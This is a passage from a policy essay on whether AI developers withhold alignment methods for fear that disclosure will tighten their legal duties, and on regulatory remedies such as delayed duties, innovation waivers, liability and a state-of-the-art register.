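The ratchet effect makes a developer worry that its own good work will raise the standard it has to meet. Some company policies have also allowed a lower standard in response to a competitor's poor work.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly state that it is making the adjustment, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar provision in 2025. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones,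 on the grounds that its own contribution to the danger would then be small.

Both companies had a practical reason for these clauses, since a careful developer that loses its customers to a careless one may achieve little for safety. In Gan's model, when one developer slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way. The industry then achieves much less than it would if the same limit applied to everyone.

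The clauses also affect a developer's reasons for revealing a method. A company whose safeguards depend on what its rivals do has an interest in giving those rivals cheap, effective safeguards, because it can then keep its own without falling behind. It has less reason to invest in an expensive method that it may drop as soon as a competitor does without it. Under a consensus standard such as the Code's best practice, several developers with clauses like these could weaken their safeguards in response to one another, even if none of them withheld a method.

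### Leaders who ask for stricter rules

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to "pace the frontier" by slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

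Anthropic also endorsed a state bill, California's SB 53, in September 2025, and the governor signed it later that month. Anthropic had been more cautious in 2024 about SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent severe harm. After legislators amended that bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

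Sceptics see companies' support for regulation as an attempt to burden rivals. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. SB 53 partly fits this reading. Anthropic had already published a safety framework before the law required one, so the law required little new from Anthropic but imposed a new obligation on any large competitor without a framework. However, the strictest duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which counts against the idea that Anthropic wanted to keep small challengers out.

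The dispute over motives hardly matters to the question of withholding, because both a sincere leader and a cynical one would reveal an alignment method if they expected a rule requiring its use. The sincere leader wants rivals to use better methods because their failures could hurt everyone, and the cynical leader wants rivals to bear the expense.

Which rules a company supports matters. SB 53 doesn't oblige developers to match the best alignment method that any of them has found, so a developer can sincerely favour such a law and still keep quiet about an expensive method. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties. Gan expects that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up.

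A company would give stronger evidence of sincerity by volunteering for a rule that burdened it more than its competitors. A speed limit that applied to every developer might do this to whichever one is ahead. In Gan's main scenario, setting the same research share for every company would stretch the 18-month period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would reduce that chance only to about 54%. If developers believe something like this, their support for audits and safety frameworks is a fairly small concession.

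### What the lack of a documented case is worth

There is no well-documented public case of a developer withholding an alignment method because it feared a legal duty. OpenAI's watermark is the nearest example, but it is not an alignment method, OpenAI disclosed its existence, and the reported motive for withholding it was fear of losing users. Google DeepMind's embargo may have delayed safety papers, but staff attributed the embargo to competition.

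How much this should reassure anyone depends on the chance that such a case would have come to light. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it 30% likely that at least one developer has withheld a method for this reason. If the public would have learned of it with a probability of 10%, the absence of a known case lowers the observer's estimate only to

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 28%

With a 60% chance of discovery, it would fall to about 15%. The chance of discovery is probably nearer the lower figure for a method that managers rejected early. The German carmakers' agreement came to light because Daimler could escape a fine by confessing, but a developer that shelves a method alone has no partner who could report it. Its staff know about the method, and some may later talk or publish something similar. To reveal the motive, though, they would have to know why managers shelved it, and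 a manager can truthfully cite the cost without mentioning regulation.

The lack of cases from 2025 is also weak evidence because developers had fairly little to gain then from withholding a method for fear of being required to use it. The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties for advanced models until August 2026, and the Code still doesn't name an alignment method that every developer must use. Developers' openness before that date therefore doesn't show how they will behave once the AI Office begins to compare their safety mitigations.

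## Rules that weaken the incentive to withhold

If a company hides a better technique because it fears a stricter duty, lawmakers can postpone the duty, reward the discovery, base the duty on something other than what companies reveal, or change who decides what is possible. Each remedy has drawbacks, and some would stop one form of withholding but encourage another.

### Waiting before a discovery becomes a duty

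Heyes (1995), in *Lagged Regulation of Energy Industries*, argues that a regulator can encourage research by deliberately delaying stricter limits. Environmental agencies often take years to turn a new technique into a stricter limit, which critics blame on incompetence or industry influence. In Heyes's model, the law obliges the regulator to tighten the limit once pollution control becomes cheaper, but the regulator chooses the length of the delay and commits to it in advance. A polluting firm and an outside supplier then both look for a cheaper technique. If the firm finds one, it uses it without paying anybody, but if only the supplier finds one, the supplier charges the firm a fee equal to the whole saving.

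Suppose the firm will operate for ten years. The new technique halves the yearly cost of compliance, from €10 million to €5 million under the present limit, and would halve it from €40 million to €20 million under the stricter one. Heyes ignores discounting, so the total cost is the sum of the yearly costs.

| Who finds the new technique | Firm's ten-year cost with a two-year delay | Firm's ten-year cost with a seven-year delay |
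|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €100 million | €100 million |
| The firm | €170 million | €95 million |
| Only the supplier | €340 million | €190 million |

If the supplier has no chance of success, the firm loses €70 million by finding the technique under a two-year delay and gains €5 million under a seven-year delay. But a firm that expects the supplier to succeed also has an incentive to find the technique itself and avoid the fee. With a 20% chance that the supplier succeeds, the firm can expect to lose €22 million by finding the technique under the shorter delay and gain €23 million under the longer one. With an 80% chance, the longer delay cuts the firm's expected gain from €122 million to €77 million, because the supplier's success would harm the firm less while the limit stays loose.

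The supplier always loses from delay, and in the example the fees it can collect fall from €170 million to €95 million. Heyes finds that suppliers already do less research than would be best for society, because they earn money from cheaper pollution control but not from cleaner air. A longer delay is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the polluter's own research decisions enough to make up for the supplier's lost effort and the extra years of pollution. Delay looks like a poor choice for pollution control if suppliers do take out about 80% of the patents, but a better one for alignment methods, which often come from the developers themselves.

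The model assumes that everybody learns of a discovery, but Heyes mentions that a firm might falsely claim its research had failed. With a seven-year delay, the firm in the example pays €95 million if it reveals the technique, €100 million if it shelves it, and €50 million if it can use it secretly under the old limit. A delay can therefore give a firm a reason not to shelve a technique, but it does much less to encourage the firm to disclose one it can use unnoticed.

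### How long the delay would have to be

In the earlier example of a firm that considers shelving a technique, revealing it is worth, in millions of euros,

30 − 78/1.1ᵀ

where T is the number of years before the duty starts. Without a duty, the savings are worth 30. The duty would leave the firm €13 million a year worse off, and a 60% chance of that is worth 78 when it begins. For a firm that gains nothing from its rivals' costs, this gives the break-even delay of about ten years mentioned earlier. With a 15-year delay, revealing is worth €11 million.

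The length of delay needed depends heavily on how much the firm values future profits. At a discount rate of 30%, which might suit a company that can't count on surviving, a little over three and a half years would be enough. Delay can also discourage disclosure by a firm that wants its rivals to face the duty. If the duty added €20 million a year to the firm's profits, lengthening the delay from four years to ten would reduce the value of revealing the technique from €59 million to €46 million.

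A ten-year delay makes little sense for AI models that change within months, but a shorter one is enough if a method soon becomes obsolete, because the duty to use it ends too. Suppose the technique in the example is useful for only three years, after which both the savings and the duty end. The developer that reveals it would break even with a delay of about 21 months. That delay would take up more than half of the technique's useful life, leaving 15 months in which the other developers would have to use it.

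The AI Office could announce that a newly revealed alignment method will not count as state of the art for a set period. It would find this promise hardest to keep for the most important methods. If a method stopped models from helping with biological weapons, officials could hardly explain after an attack why they had let other developers wait 21 months. Heyes thinks agencies can make a delay credible by building it into their review procedures and by earning a reputation for keeping to it. The AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, so it has had little time to earn that reputation.

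### Rewards for the innovator

A regulator could instead give the inventor more time than its competitors. With deadlines of four years for the competitors in the worked example and ten for the inventor, revealing the technique would be profitable if the competitors' costs of adopting it raised the inventor's profit at all. The public would get most of the benefit six years sooner than if every firm waited ten years. Heyes considered delays that depend on who made the discovery, but expected legal barriers to such unequal treatment.

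In 1977 the US Congress added innovation waivers to the clean air and water laws. A waiver gave a plant extra time to meet a limit while it developed a new technique, much as the EU now exempts plants that test emerging techniques. Ashford, Ayers and Stone (1985), in *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation*, report that the air waivers largely failed. By January 1980 the EPA had approved none of the five applications it had received under the provision for new plants, and one of about 18 under the provision for existing plants.

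A new plant had to show both that nobody had adequately demonstrated its technique and that the technique would work, and the EPA gave no guidance on how to do both. The time limits also deterred firms. An existing plant could get up to five years beyond its normal deadline, but no extra time if the technique failed. A new plant could get up to seven years, and then up to three more to install conventional equipment.

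The EPA's enforcement office ran the scheme. According to agency staff, it interpreted the waivers narrowly because it feared that many firms would use them to buy time, and it didn't publicise them. The office never received the large number of applications it had feared.

The Pennsylvania Electric Company applied in November 1977 to clean the coal for its Homer City power station before burning it, instead of installing a scrubber. The EPA took several years to decide whether the system was innovative. The plant cut its sulphur dioxide emissions from more than 3.0 pounds per million British thermal units of heat to 1.4, but missed the limit of 1.2. The EPA imposed no penalty, because the company had tried in good faith and the new system was expected to cost less, use less energy and produce less waste than a scrubber. Ashford and colleagues think a waiver needs this "fail-soft" treatment,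 with close monitoring to prevent abuse, since few firms will take a technical risk if an honest failure leads to a heavy fine.

The water waiver had clearer criteria, but the EPA issued its final rule only in June 1984, and no waiver could run past July 1987. Applicants also had to show that their technique could work across an industry, although the EPA accepted as few as two plants as evidence. A firm that feared the ratchet would therefore have had to give officials the evidence they needed to tighten every firm's limit. Ashford and colleagues suggest requiring innovators to offer their technique for sale as a condition of a waiver. This would spread the technique and earn the innovator some money, but it would also make it easier for regulators to require other firms to use it.

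These results are better evidence of how the EPA ran the waivers than of whether a well-run scheme would work. The AI Office might have the same trouble, because it would grant exemptions from rules it also enforces. A developer excused from a safety limit might also cause a disaster, whereas a power station with a waiver emits somewhat too much sulphur dioxide for a few years. A safer waiver would let a developer replace an established alignment method with a new one under close supervision, but still require the developer to keep the overall risk acceptable.

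Under paid licensing, competitors with a duty to adopt a technique would have to pay its inventor. In the worked example, the firm breaks even on revealing its technique if competitors together pay it about €5.7 million a year once the duty applies. Unocal's petrol patent shows why officials should settle the licence terms before they adopt a standard. Licences for alignment techniques would be harder to enforce, because the owner can't easily tell from a rival's model how the rival trained it.

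A prize of a little over €23 million would also let the inventor break even on revealing the technique, and competitors could then use it free of charge. But the sponsor would have to estimate the inventor's losses, which the inventor has an incentive to exaggerate. Expensive methods could also require very large prizes. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers cost €237 million a year to run in the earlier example, so a lasting duty to run them would cost more than €2 billion in present value at a 10% discount rate.

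### Duties that don't follow what firms reveal

A charge on each unit of harm rewards a better technique even if officials never learn how it works. In Ambec and Coria's model, a charge combined with a standard also makes withholding a technique more expensive. Tradable permits, the alternative Ackerman and Stewart preferred, don't necessarily have the same effect. Driesen (2003), in *Does Emissions Trading Encourage Innovation?*, considers two plants that each emit 200 tons and a regulator that wants to cut the total by 100. Under a uniform limit, each plant cuts 50 tons. If they can trade, the plant with lower costs may cut 100 and sell credit for the extra 50 to the other, which cuts nothing.

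Permit trading achieves the same total reduction as a comparable limit, but the plant with high costs, which has most to gain from a new technique, no longer needs one. Driesen therefore expects trading to produce less innovation overall than such a limit if the government gives the permits away. He accepts that making polluters buy a permit for every ton can create an incentive to innovate. Popp's finding that scrubbers removed more sulphur dioxide after 1990 counts against a sweeping version of Driesen's argument. But the sulphur dioxide trading programme also tightened its limits in stages over many years, which Congress could have done without trading.

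Regulators can charge polluters for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emit, but no one has found a comparable unit for harm from AI. Officials could charge developers for each serious incident, but developers would then have a reason to hide incidents, which regulators need to know about more urgently than alignment methods.

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. In a negligence case, a competitor's better method can help prove that the company was careless, as the radios did in the tugboat case. Under strict liability the victim doesn't need that proof, so one developer's discovery doesn't raise the others' legal standard. A developer would adopt any method that cost less than the damages it expected to avoid.

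Liability works only if the developer can pay for the harm. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing €100 billion of harm, and its developer has assets of €20 billion. The expected harm is €1 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is at most €200 million a year. It would reject a method that removed the danger for €300 million a year, although society would gain from it. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap if an insurer were willing to cover such a loss. Victims would also have to prove that the model caused the harm, which could be difficult after a cyberattack or a mass manipulation campaign.

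In American negligence cases, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already bars plaintiffs from using a precaution taken after an accident as proof that the defendant had been negligent. Without the rule, a shop that repaired a broken stair after a customer fell would be creating evidence against itself. The plaintiff may still mention the repair for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the shop denies it.

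The rule solves only part of the problem. A court can still expect the precaution in future, and federal courts have mostly declined to apply the rule to precautions taken by someone other than the defendant, so a developer's improvement could still count against its competitors. The AI Office could make a similar promise not to treat a new safeguard as proof that an earlier model broke the law. This would be more modest than a delay and easier to keep. It might have helped after the incidents of summer 2026, when the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they had changed.

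Fixed limits on risk would make a developer's duty independent of the methods it uses. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that regulators define acceptable risk as a number and then verify statistically whether a system stays within it. For example, an evaluator who wants to be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than 1 of every 10,000 attempts needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. A developer that passes gains nothing by hiding how it did so, as long as everyone believes that the limit will stay the same. In Puller's model, a monopolist innovated if it believed this and otherwise developed nothing.

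But companies then have a reason to look less capable before officials set the limit. No one knows what level is safe, which is also the problem that defeated the EPA with toxic air pollutants. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, has brought experts together to work towards standard risk tiers for advanced AI, but a complete standard needs further work, according to *Risk Tiers*. Meeting even a sensible limit would be weak evidence against rare disasters, because 30,000 ordinary tests can miss a failure that occurs only when a determined attacker finds the right prompt.

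Publicly funded research weakens the incentive much as an outside supplier does, because a university can publish an alignment method without complying with the resulting duty. If public researchers had a 50% chance of revealing the technique in the worked example, on the same timetable, the advantage of withholding it would fall from €23 million to about €12 million. However, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay them much higher salaries and can give them unrestricted access to their models. Public funding would have to pay for comparable access as well as staff.

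### Who decides what is state of the art

Under the Code, developers first judge for themselves whether their methods are good enough. The Oxford Martin initiative and The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, want outside experts to have a larger role. Their joint memo, *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati et al., 2026), argues that the state of the art should emerge from scientific debate among academics, civil society, independent experts and companies. Anyone could propose a better method if peer review, independent reproduction or a structured survey of experts supported the claim.

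The memo proposes three tests for a method. Availability means developers can feasibly adopt it. Proportionality means it balances effectiveness and burden well, although uncertain or severe risks can justify a greater burden. Verifiability means people other than the developer can check the claims made for it.

To apply these tests, the AI Office and its advisers would first look for gaps in current practice. Companies and outside researchers would then submit evidence on how to fill them, through secure channels if necessary. The AI Office would decide, with help from the EU's scientific panel in difficult cases, whether a method had become state of the art, and would announce the result. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) also recommends a public register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive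 details.

The availability test could reward secrecy, as the similar condition for BAT does. If company A has an expensive alignment method and the AI Office treats secret methods as unavailable, A can keep its method out of the register by not disclosing it. Under the memo's proposal, partial disclosure would be enough when full details would raise security concerns or make a method less effective. This would help companies that want to share a method safely, but it wouldn't stop a company from withholding a method to keep it off the register.

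Verifiability has the same weakness, because outsiders can't check a claim that A never makes. The AI Office could reduce the advantage of secrecy by counting a method as available whenever its owner could license it on reasonable terms, and by holding A to any method A already uses. The Office would also need A's figures to judge proportionality, and A could exaggerate the burden. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a paper by AI Office staff and others, explores the related question of how evaluations can provide meaningful information about risks without an excessive burden, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). If officials could measure the burden independently, they would depend less on A's account.

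A good register would also strengthen the ratchet. In the worked example with a one-year wait, revealing the technique is worth about €6 million to the firm if the chance of a duty is 20%. If a register raised that chance to 60%, revealing it would cost the firm €41 million. But the register would help a firm that wanted its rivals to face the duty. The proposal is therefore likely to encourage firms to reveal methods when a duty would favour them and to make them more reluctant to reveal others, unless the AI Office combines it with a delay or a reward.

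Independent experts are less likely than an industry working group to protect present practice. According to the Future of Life Institute, the scientific panel has up to 60 members, who took office on 1 June 2026 and can request information. Agence Europe reports in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* that members may not work for a developer or have a contract with one while they serve. But people who work outside the companies may not know which methods to ask about. The AI Office would also have more to do, and the think tank interface already considers the Office's ability to implement the Code decisive for the Code's success.

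### Finding methods that companies have shelved

Developers already have to tell the AI Office about the safety mitigations they use or plan to use, but not about methods they tested and rejected. A duty to report promising tests in confidence would close this gap. As in the Seville process, confidentiality would protect the developer from competitors but not from stricter safety requirements. A separate body could receive the reports and pass on only general findings, but this might keep an urgent safety improvement from the regulator.

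A reporting duty works only if breaches might be detected. The firm in the worked example gains €23 million by shelving its technique. A fine would have to be about €230 million to cancel that gain if the chance of discovery were 10%, or about €58 million if it were 40%. Audits could raise that chance. Schuett and colleagues suggest that independent auditors should verify whether companies follow their own safety policies, and that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. An auditor with access to experiment logs and budgets could find a successful trial that managers never mentioned.

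Employees are likely to know about a promising safety trial before any auditor does. Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report a breach of the law or a danger to the public, and shelving an optional safety method may be neither. If companies had a duty to report promising tests, failing to report one would be a breach, and an employee would have to reveal only the method, not prove why managers rejected it.

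All these measures work against concealment, but like the EU's Incite centre, they may give managers a reason to cancel a promising project before the regulator hears of it. Regulators could limit this by rewarding companies for reporting tests, including failed ones, and by promising not to base a duty on a single early result.

### Principles or detailed rules

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and avoid prescribing methods. Regulators would closely supervise how developers comply and would quickly build their own expertise. Schuett and colleagues base this recommendation on the assumptions that risks and safety practices are still poorly understood, and that officials can judge a company's methods more easily than they can write detailed rules. They also assume that developers are best placed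 to improve safety but can't be trusted to do enough unsupervised, and that developers are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty.

On this view, a principle encourages developers to look for cheaper or better methods because they may use whatever they find. A rule that prescribes a method removes that incentive. For example, a rule might require developers to train models on human feedback. Research from 2024 suggested that changing how a model internally represents harmful behaviour might be more effective at making it refuse harmful requests. A developer bound by the rule would have had to keep using the older method even if the newer one worked better.

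This is a good argument against freezing a method in law, but it doesn't remove the ratchet effect. A principle can tighten faster than a rule, because an official who wants to call a company's risk unacceptable can cite a competitor's new method without drafting a new rule. Schuett and colleagues also expect regulation to become more detailed as best practices emerge. A developer that believes this will expect a method it demonstrates today to become a rule later, and the regulator can't easily promise otherwise. Principles also give a well-informed company more room to persuade an inexperienced regulator that no better method exists.

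Schuett and colleagues accept that detailed rules may be better once adequate safety measures exist, if outsiders can improve them as well as developers can, and if legal certainty is a priority. American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules, which regulators later made more principle-based. Some AI duties can already be specific, for example by listing the information developers must report about their models.

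One proposal for safeguards against misuse is that standard-setting bodies specify a result, such as a certain resistance to jailbreaks, and let developers choose the method. This resembles an emission limit, and officials could still raise the required resistance whenever a developer did better. To weaken the ratchet, they would also have to announce when they will next revise the figure and whether they will base it on the best developer's performance or the average. A developer with a better method could then work out whether revealing it is likely to put it at a disadvantage before the method becomes obsolete.
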